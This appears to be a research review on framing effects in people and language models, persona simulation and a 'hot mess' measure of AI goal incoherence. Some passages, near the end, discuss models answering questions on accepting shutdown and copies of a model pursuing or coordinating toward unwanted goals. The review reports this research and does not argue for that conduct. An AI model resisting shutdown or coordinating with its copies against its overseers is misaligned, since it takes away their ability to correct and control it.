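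They also ran a version of the shuffle test by swapping in another participant's behaviour. In tasks about risk and delay, their scores imply that Cross-Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 45% with that person's own behaviour in the prompt, 42% with someone else's, and 41% with none. In the other three groups of tasks, using the person's own behaviour instead of someone else's raised the probability by less than two percentage points. These gains may understate how much people's behaviour carries over between tasks, because the model also had the person's earlier choices in the task it was predicting.

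When Asano and colleagues left a task out of the training data, Cross-Centaur was slightly better than Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks and slightly worse on three. One of the three was a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble, the closest of the twelve to a framing problem. This is consistent with evidence that people who are susceptible to framing on one task aren't reliably susceptible on another. If a person's risky choices are only loosely related across tasks, no model can predict them well from that person's choices on a different task.

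### Predicting people's choices in framing problems

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested both individual predictions and group biases. They analysed the choices of 1,648 people, who each talked to a chatbot and then faced one of six classic decision problems, shown in only one wording. Three problems involved framing, and three tested whether people favour an option because it is the status quo. The chat was either easy, such as yes-or-no questions about music, or demanding, with sums to do and details to remember. They had GPT-4.1 answer as each person, at temperature 0, using that person's demographics and chat transcript.

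On a problem like the disease problem, the human framing effect was at most about 10 percentage points after the easy chat and 36 after the demanding one. Pilli and Nallur report a standardised measure, and these figures are the largest gaps consistent with it. With a minimal instruction to act as a study participant, GPT-4.1 showed effects of up to 77 and 94 points, but it predicted 60% of individual choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

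A model could get both results by always predicting the majority choice under each wording. If people's choices were balanced around 50%, a 36-point effect would mean that 68% took the sure option under one wording and 32% under the other. The strategy would then be right 68% of the time and produce a framing effect of 100 points. After the easy chat, it would be right about 55% of the time. The average is 61% or 62%, about what GPT-4.1 achieved with a description of each person and a transcript of what they had said.

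Pilli and Nallur also replaced people's replies in the transcripts with random text, and prediction accuracy barely changed. Including the chat had raised accuracy from 47% to 63% on a problem about choosing between a car and public transport, but what people said doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. They had talked about their taste in pop music, which probably had little bearing on the problem, so a more relevant conversation might have helped.

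Because each participant saw only one wording, this experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1 identified which people are susceptible to framing. To test that, researchers would have to give each person both wordings, well separated in time, and check whether the people who change their answers are the same ones whose personas do.

### Group averages and few whole people

A simulated population can be realistic even if its respondents don't closely match particular people. But simulated respondents also combine opinions in ways that real people seldom do.

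Park and colleagues compared real and simulated answers to the General Social Survey. Among real people, the average correlation was 0.12 between answers to two questions and 0.26 between attitudes and political ideology. Among respondents simulated from demographics, the figures were 0.36 and 0.57. A single underlying dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in people's answers and 43% of the variation in the simulated ones. The simulated conservatives mostly kept to the expected positions, while real conservatives disagree with one another about many things. Adding interviews and survey answers lowered the three figures to 0.21, 0.38 and 24%, still well above the human ones. Huang, Li and Shao found that a model that answers each question separately can make the opposite error.

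This is what one would expect if the simulations lack the person-by-item signal. In Twin-2K-500, that signal made up nine tenths of people's stable departures from the average, so most of what distinguishes one respondent from another is particular likes, dislikes and judgments that a general description doesn't predict. A model given a demographic persona fills them in with whatever is typical of the group, so the population it simulates consists largely of group averages. Basing simulated respondents on two-hour interviews can make some of them recognisable by their opinions, but so far not by their choices when money is at stake.

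## Which human unit to use when judging a model's goal coherence

A hundred runs of one model are not a hundred people, and so far they don't reliably copy any one person either. Anyone who defends a model by pointing out that people show framing effects too therefore has to choose a human unit, meaning the human thing to compare the model with. The defence concerns goal coherence, the degree to which a chooser's behaviour fits one stable set of aims across situations and wordings. As a series of steps, it looks like this:

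1. People show framing effects.
2. People have goals.
3. So a chooser can show framing effects and still have goals.
4. Language models show similar framing effects.
5. So these effects don't show that language models lack goals.

This form is a reconstruction, but parts of it have been published. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) list three failings that critics hold against models: they act differently when a problem is framed differently, their actions don't match their stated beliefs, and their probabilities break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do all of these things. Instead of going on to step 5, they ask how consistent a chooser's actions must be before attributing beliefs to it helps predict those actions, and they test models against that standard.

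Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the same kind of reply to the objection that models only match patterns. Human thinking also relies heavily on pattern recognition, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. But they don't extend this reply to framing. A slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a unified goal. They call this instability "potentially the most serious threat" to crediting models with beliefs and desires.

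According to *Do LLMs have desires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some people have inferred that models have goals and values because models' choices between pairs of options are orderly in the way human choices are (a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The post objects that goals motivate behaviour. People show that they value something by working for it, and a model choosing between A and B has no chance to do that. Framing tests don't give it that chance either. Even if the defence is sound, it only removes one argument against models having goals and isn't evidence that they do.

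### From groups to individuals

"People show framing effects" can mean that the percentages in a group change with the wording, or that individual people change their choices. The 1981 experiment measured only the percentages. Step 2 is about individuals, because each of the 307 students had goals but the group did not. Step 3 follows only if the same chooser has both the framing effect and the goals.

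This slip doesn't defeat the defence, because a group can't show a framing effect unless some of its members would choose differently under the other wording. But it limits how large an effect can be excused on these grounds. If each person has some chance of gambling under each wording, the group's framing effect is the average of the individual effects. Apart from sampling error, the 50-point effect in 1981 implies that at least one person had an effect of 50 points or more, but not that anyone's was larger than 50. The close replications imply only that at least one person had an effect of 22 points or more.

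For some models, the 1981 result is enough for a human comparison. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), when the gamble had about the original one-third chance of saving everyone, GPT-3 chose it 11.3% of the time if the outcomes were described as people being saved and 60.0% if they were described as people dying, a gap of 49 points. The gap averaged 29 points across all the chances tested, so whether GPT-3 has a human match also depends on which version of the problem a researcher picks.

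An imaginary model that gambles in 10% of runs under the gain wording and 90% under the loss wording has a framing effect of 80 percentage points. The group results mentioned so far don't guarantee that any person has an effect that large.

### Repairing the first premise

The obvious fix is to replace step 1 with a claim about individuals, based on people who answered both wordings. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, 28% of students chose differently the second time. Wyszynski and Diederich's online participants changed their choice on 35% of matching pairs on average, and at least one participant changed on all 32 pairs.

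If a researcher randomly pairs the imaginary model's runs, one from each wording, 81% of pairs will shift in the usual direction (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% in reverse, so 82% will differ. The model is therefore far less consistent than the average person in that experiment, but more consistent than the least consistent person. The repaired defence applies to the model, but the defence now depends on a few unusual people rather than a habit everybody shares.

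The evidence that those unusual people have goals comes from what they do outside the gambles. They signed up for a study, sat through it and passed its attention checks, and presumably they also hold jobs and make plans. For people, step 2 relies on this other behaviour, and a model needs similar evidence from outside the framing experiment. Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents may provide some. These agents break an objective into parts, write and test code over many steps, and change the plan when something fails. On the other hand, the user sets the objective, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training, hidden instructions and the user's requests all influence behaviour with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether these agents have goals.

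The disease problem is also a poor test of whether a chooser lacks goals. Someone whose only aim is to minimise expected deaths has no reason to prefer either program, since both save 200 people on average, and can let the wording decide without increasing expected deaths. A better test would make the gamble worse, for example by lowering its chance of saving all 600 people to one quarter, so that it saves 150 on average. A chooser who still gambled under the loss wording would be giving up 50 expected lives because of the wording. That would be much stronger evidence that the chooser, whether a person or a model, does not aim to save lives.

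### Five possible comparisons

The table applies five human units to the imaginary model, with the measurement on the model that matches each of them.

| Human unit | Matching measurement on the model | Result for the 10%/90% model |
|---|---|---|
| One person on one occasion | One conversation | A single answer can't be inconsistent |
| One person over time | Many fresh runs under both wordings | 82% of pairs differ, so it is highly inconsistent on this problem |
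| A representative sample | One run for each of many personas | An 80-point shift, but no verdict on goals |
| An organisation | The decision of many copies under a fixed procedure | Depends mostly on the procedure |
| A person acting in a role | Runs in which the role supplies an aim and one option serves it better | Unknown until someone runs the test |

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the charge of instability by suggesting that every session with a model may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This amounts to choosing one person on one occasion as the human unit. The agent in a chess session might want to win and have no interest in poetry, while the agent in another session might want only to write a good poem. On this view, two runs that disagree about the disease problem are no more inconsistent than two people who disagree.

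The reply is plausible for a chess game, where a wish to win explains dozens of moves. It is much less plausible for the imaginary model, whose sessions end after one letter. A goal that lasts for one letter explains only that letter, and knowing it wouldn't let an observer predict the next session.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much depends on the session, though for beliefs rather than goals. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about an uncertain fact, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. They collected five lines of reasoning for each case, then continued each one five times with a request for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which line of reasoning the model was continuing. Both the network and the session seem to matter, because answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict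 decisions that followed another, but answers from the same line usually predicted them better.

Comparing the model with one person over time avoids the problem of the one-letter goal, because fresh runs show what the same network does repeatedly. The repaired defence also depends on this comparison, since under step 2 goals belong to people who persist over time. The match isn't exact, because people are consistent partly through remembering their earlier answers. Testing people who had forgotten the first wording would give a fairer human figure.

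Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the possibility that the instability is only apparent. A model might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and give different answers because different prompts suggest that the user wants different things. The imaginary model could then be coherent, but its goal would have nothing to do with the 600 people. However, some goal can be found to fit any record of choices, even if it is only "gamble when the question mentions dying". A proposed goal should therefore also predict choices that weren't used to come up with it. For example, if the model wants to please, telling it that the user admires caution should reduce its gambling under both wordings.

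### Whether consistency is a stable trait in people

If the standard is one person over time, the choice of person may matter. If some people are reliably consistent and others reliably erratic, a model could resemble either type. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested whether consistency of choice is a stable trait. They used three studies of their own and five published datasets, with more than 1,600 participants in total.

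The researchers studied whether people's choices were consistent with each other, not how framing affected them. In their own experiments, people divided sums of money between themselves and their best friend at changing exchange rates, so that giving up one unit might bring the friend more or less than one. Someone who picks one division when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one they picked. They contradict themselves if they later choose the rejected division when the preferred one would have cost less. One score measures how much money a person's contradictions in effect waste, and another is the size of the largest set of their choices that contains no contradiction.

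Most participants were highly consistent, far more so than simulated participants who chose at random, but their scores did not distinguish well between people. In the preregistered second study, 148 people completed 40 choices twice in each of three layouts. Within each layout, lasting differences between people accounted for 43% to 52% of the variance in the waste score. Across layouts, they accounted for only about 40%, although the underlying task was the same, so the people who looked most consistent with a slider were often not the most consistent with a diagram.

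Five months later, 97 of them returned, and the figure for the diagram layout across that gap was 51%, so the differences that existed were fairly durable. The researchers also let people revise some of their choices, in case they had contradicted themselves by accident, but this improved neither their consistency nor the reliability of the scores.

Nitsch and colleagues tentatively conclude that the scores are unreliable because people differ so little, not because measurement is especially noisy. They report that one of a person's scores predicted the other about half as well as the population average did. That is hard to reconcile with a reliability near 50%, which should give the two predictions about the same squared error. Even so, a person's earlier score seems to predict their later one no better than the population average does.

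If people are similarly consistent, researchers can test whether a model reaches the typical human level without first choosing a person to compare it with. But this result doesn't justify excusing an erratic model on the grounds that it resembles an erratic type of person, because these tests barely identify such a type. None of the tasks reworded identical options as gains and losses, so a person could do well on all of them and still let the wording change their choice in the disease problem.

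### Samples and organisations

Suppose the imaginary model keeps its 10% and 90% when each run has a different persona. Judged against a representative sample, its 80-point shift is nearly four times the 22-point shift that people show in close replications. A researcher who wants simulated participants should therefore reject it. But this comparison can't tell us whether the model's goals are coherent, because a sample has no aims that its percentages could fit.

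An organisation is different, since people routinely say that a company wants to expand or that a court believes a witness. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents, with beliefs and aims that can differ from those of their members. They also explain that a group needs a procedure to keep its combined views consistent if it is to act as one agent. Suppose three judges must decide whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. One judge says yes to both, one accepts only the contract, and one accepts only the breach. A majority affirms each point, yet two of the three judges would find the defendant not liable. The majority views are therefore inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent, as in Condorcet's circular majority. The judges can prevent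 this by voting on the two points and letting the verdict follow from those votes.

The matching measurement on a model is the decision that several copies reach under a fixed procedure. With simple majority voting, 11 copies of the imaginary model would gamble about 0.03% of the time under the gain wording and 99.97% under the loss wording. Voting removes the random disagreement between copies but leaves an almost complete framing effect. Committees of 11 students drawn at random from each group in 1981 would similarly have voted to gamble about 6% of the time under the gain wording and 98% under the loss wording.

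A different procedure could remove the framing effect. If the copies had to restate every problem in one standard form (200 people live and 400 die) before voting, and both wordings led to the same restatement, they would vote on identical text and show no framing effect, however strongly each copy reacts to "saved" and "die". An organisation's coherence is therefore weak evidence about whether one copy has coherent goals, although it may be what matters to someone who uses a team of models.

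### A person acting in a role

People in a role often set their own inclinations aside. A nurse deciding which patient to treat first, for example, follows the hospital's rules regardless of how they feel about risk. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly treats a model's coherent beliefs and helpful or harmless intentions as traits of a character, which researchers can measure from behaviour. How consistently models showed these traits depended on their size, fine-tuning and prompt. The paper warns that its claim depends on how a researcher defines belief or intention in terms of behaviour.

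A researcher can test a model in a role by stating the aim and checking whether the model's choices follow it under different wordings. Smolin and Wilder did this with decisions such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. One prompt might tell the model to order the test if the chance of disease is above 20%. Another might say that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test, and a third might offer a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. All three imply the same 20% cut-off for anyone who maximises the expected result.

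The researchers estimated each model's actual cut-off, the chance of disease above which it acted. Weaker models used different cut-offs for equivalent prompts, often higher ones when acting meant placing a bet. Of the three models shown in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated cut-offs. The researchers describe these framing effects as largely absent in the strongest models. They don't call the effects irrational, since risk aversion could explain extra caution about bets.

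In the same experiments, nine models gave 16 kinds of answer per case, on up to 500 cases in each of three fields. Smolin and Wilder tried to explain all 16 with a single number per case, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, this number usually ordered about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly on answers not used to estimate it. Even the weaker models' answers tended to rise and fall with one underlying belief, though the wording changed the degree of belief at which they acted.

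This experiment supports step 3 better than the human comparison does, because it shows a framing effect and a fairly coherent state in the same system. However, the coherent state is a belief, and the prompt supplied the aim. The experiment shows that strong models can steadily pursue an aim they are given, but it doesn't show what they pursue otherwise.

A researcher could give the imaginary model the role of a health official who must minimise expected deaths, then offer it a choice between saving 200 people for certain and the worsened gamble, which saves 150 on average. If the model chose the certain option under both wordings, its framing effect would be limited to choices where both options have the same expected deaths and the role favours neither. If it still gambled in 90% of runs under the loss wording, the wording would be overriding the role.

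Not every inconsistency counts against a chooser. In *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that violating each is sometimes justified, if the chooser has a recognisable reason and makes it clear. An official might reasonably treat an outbreak and a storm differently. Such a reason is harder to find for treating "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 dead" differently, unless the official takes "200" to mean "at least 200".

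### The "hot mess" measure of incoherence

The best-known attempt to measure whether models act like coherent agents began with a survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead, in an essay on what he called the hot mess theory, that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some listed a total of 60 machine learning models, animals, famous people and human organisations. Five raters ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence.

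The raters tended to rank more intelligent living creatures as less coherent, and they did the same within organisations and within machine learning models. They also thought the models were much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein called the study a pilot and said its main weakness was that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also suggested that clever creatures may look incoherent only because people can't follow their plans.

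The survey question asked raters both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on LessWrong observed that these can differ, since an agent may skilfully pursue many unrelated aims. The survey may therefore have measured how simple an entity's goals are. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub argued that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

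In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. They ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times in most of their tests and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the fraction of total error due to variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose wrong answers average out to the right one scores 1. The researchers compare bias errors to pursuing a wrong goal and variance errors to industrial accidents.

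The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about matters such as whether a model would accept being shut down. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Question difficulty might explain this, since harder questions produce more mistakes of every kind, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning than usual for that question were more incoherent than those with shorter reasoning, though their accuracy differed little.

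Size had a less regular effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, and the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

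A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that coherence stayed the same or increased in most of the experiments on model size. One of the paper's researchers replied that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But those two settings are the 2023 survey and the small networks, so the evidence from actual language models remains mixed.

The post's more basic objection was to the word "incoherence". A model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. In the discussion below the post, another of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract listed for the conference version has "incoherence".

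The measure is also hard to apply to framing because it needs a right answer, and the disease problem has none. Suppose someone declares the sure option correct, scoring it 0 and the gamble 1. Under the gain wording, the imaginary model averages 0.1, so its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance 0.09. Under the loss wording, they are 0.81 and 0.09. If the two wordings count as two questions, variance makes up 18% of the total error. If they count as random variations of one question, the average is 0.5, and variance makes up 50%. The same behaviour therefore looks either mostly like consistent error or half like noise, depending on how the wordings are counted. Hägele and colleagues faced a version of this choice in their multiple-choice tests, where they counted changes in the worked examples before a question as randomness.

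### Two consistent people with opposite aims

The measure can also show incoherence when every contributor is perfectly coherent. Suppose a town has decided to leave its budget unchanged, and Ann and Ben each set it many times. Ann always raises spending by 10%, and Ben always cuts it by 10%.

| Who sets the budget | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 0 | 0 |
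| Ben | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann half the time, Ben the other half | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| One person who tosses a coin each time | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Ann and Ben each pursue a stable aim that the town doesn't share. When pooled, they get the highest possible incoherence score, as does the person who tosses a coin. With one outcome per run, no calculation can distinguish the last two rows.

The joint-answer test could distinguish these cases. If each run involved setting three separate budgets, Ann and Ben would each move all three in the same direction every time, while the coin-tosser would do so only a quarter of the time. But the researcher who proposed the new name acknowledged that the paper had not studied whether errors within one transcript are correlated. A model could therefore score high on error-incoherence either because it acts inconsistently within every run or because it competently pursues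 a different goal in each one.

One commenter on the post thought a model that picked a goal at random and pursued it competently would be unstable, because it would lose track of the goal, pick another the next day and end up flailing. This worry is reasonable for a system that forgets, but within one conversation the transcript can preserve the goal for thousands of steps. Another commenter pointed out that varied behavior is sometimes the best policy. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves unpredictably, and a measure that compared each move with one "right" move would count that skill as incoherence.

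One of the paper's researchers defended the measure differently, arguing that if a model's unwanted goals vary from run to run, its copies are at least less likely to work towards the same bad outcome. This argument is about what many copies do together, so it matters less whether each copy is an Ann, a Ben or a coin-tosser.

### One agent or the combined effect of many copies

Perhaps the right human unit depends on the question. A test of whether a model has goals should compare it with one person over time, or with a person in a role, because those are the human units that have goals and can show them repeatedly. But if the question is what will happen when a company runs a million copies of the model, the right comparison is with the million people who would otherwise have made the decisions.

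The second comparison can be alarming even if no copy has any goals. About 100,000 of a million copies of the imaginary model would gamble under the gain wording, and about 900,000 would under the loss wording. Chance would rarely move either total by more than a thousand. Among a million people who behaved as in the close replications, about 370,000 would gamble under the gain wording and 590,000 under the loss wording. Changing one sentence in the instructions would shift the number of gamblers by about 800,000 among the copies but only 220,000 among the people.

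Adding copies reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If *v* is the variance of one copy's choice and *ρ* is the correlation between the choices of two copies, the average choice of *N* copies has this variance:

*v* × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

Suppose a single coin toss decides which wording all the copies get. Then *v* is 0.25 and *ρ* is 0.64, so the variance can't fall below 0.16, however many copies there are. Two independent choosers, each with their own wording, would have a variance of only 0.125. If each copy gets its own coin toss instead, *ρ* is zero, and a million copies will gamble very close to half the time. So how far a bias cancels depends on who writes the prompts as well as on the model.

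Hägele and colleagues found the same division when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and the bias did not change. They add that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because many actions can't be undone. Errors may average out over a million small loans, but other loans or decisions can't cancel the damage from a mistake at a power station.

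Using several different models would help more if their biases differed. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that answers to open-ended requests were very similar, both when one model answered repeatedly and when different models answered. Similar writing doesn't prove similar decision biases, though, since two models could produce the same metaphor and still react differently to a choice worded as a loss. Chandramouli and Gernand provide more direct evidence on framing. All six of their models shifted in the usual direction, so averaging across them would not have cancelled their framing effects.

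A good objection to letting the question decide the unit is that people can then choose the unit that gives the verdict they want. A defender of the imaginary model can treat each session as a separate person and find no inconsistency, while a critic can treat all the sessions as one person and find a great deal. Both can claim that their question required it. Researchers can limit this by naming the unit and the matching measurement before they collect data, and by applying the same unit to the human figures. A critic who compares a model's fresh runs with people who remember their first answer, for example, is using different units for the two.

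The two questions are also related. Copies that share a goal may coordinate once they can see one another's decisions, and their combined effect could then be much larger than the sum of their separate tendencies. Copies that share only a framing effect might instead correct one another if some of them received the other wording. We can't distinguish these cases from isolated runs, such as those in Wang and Zhang's voting dilemma.
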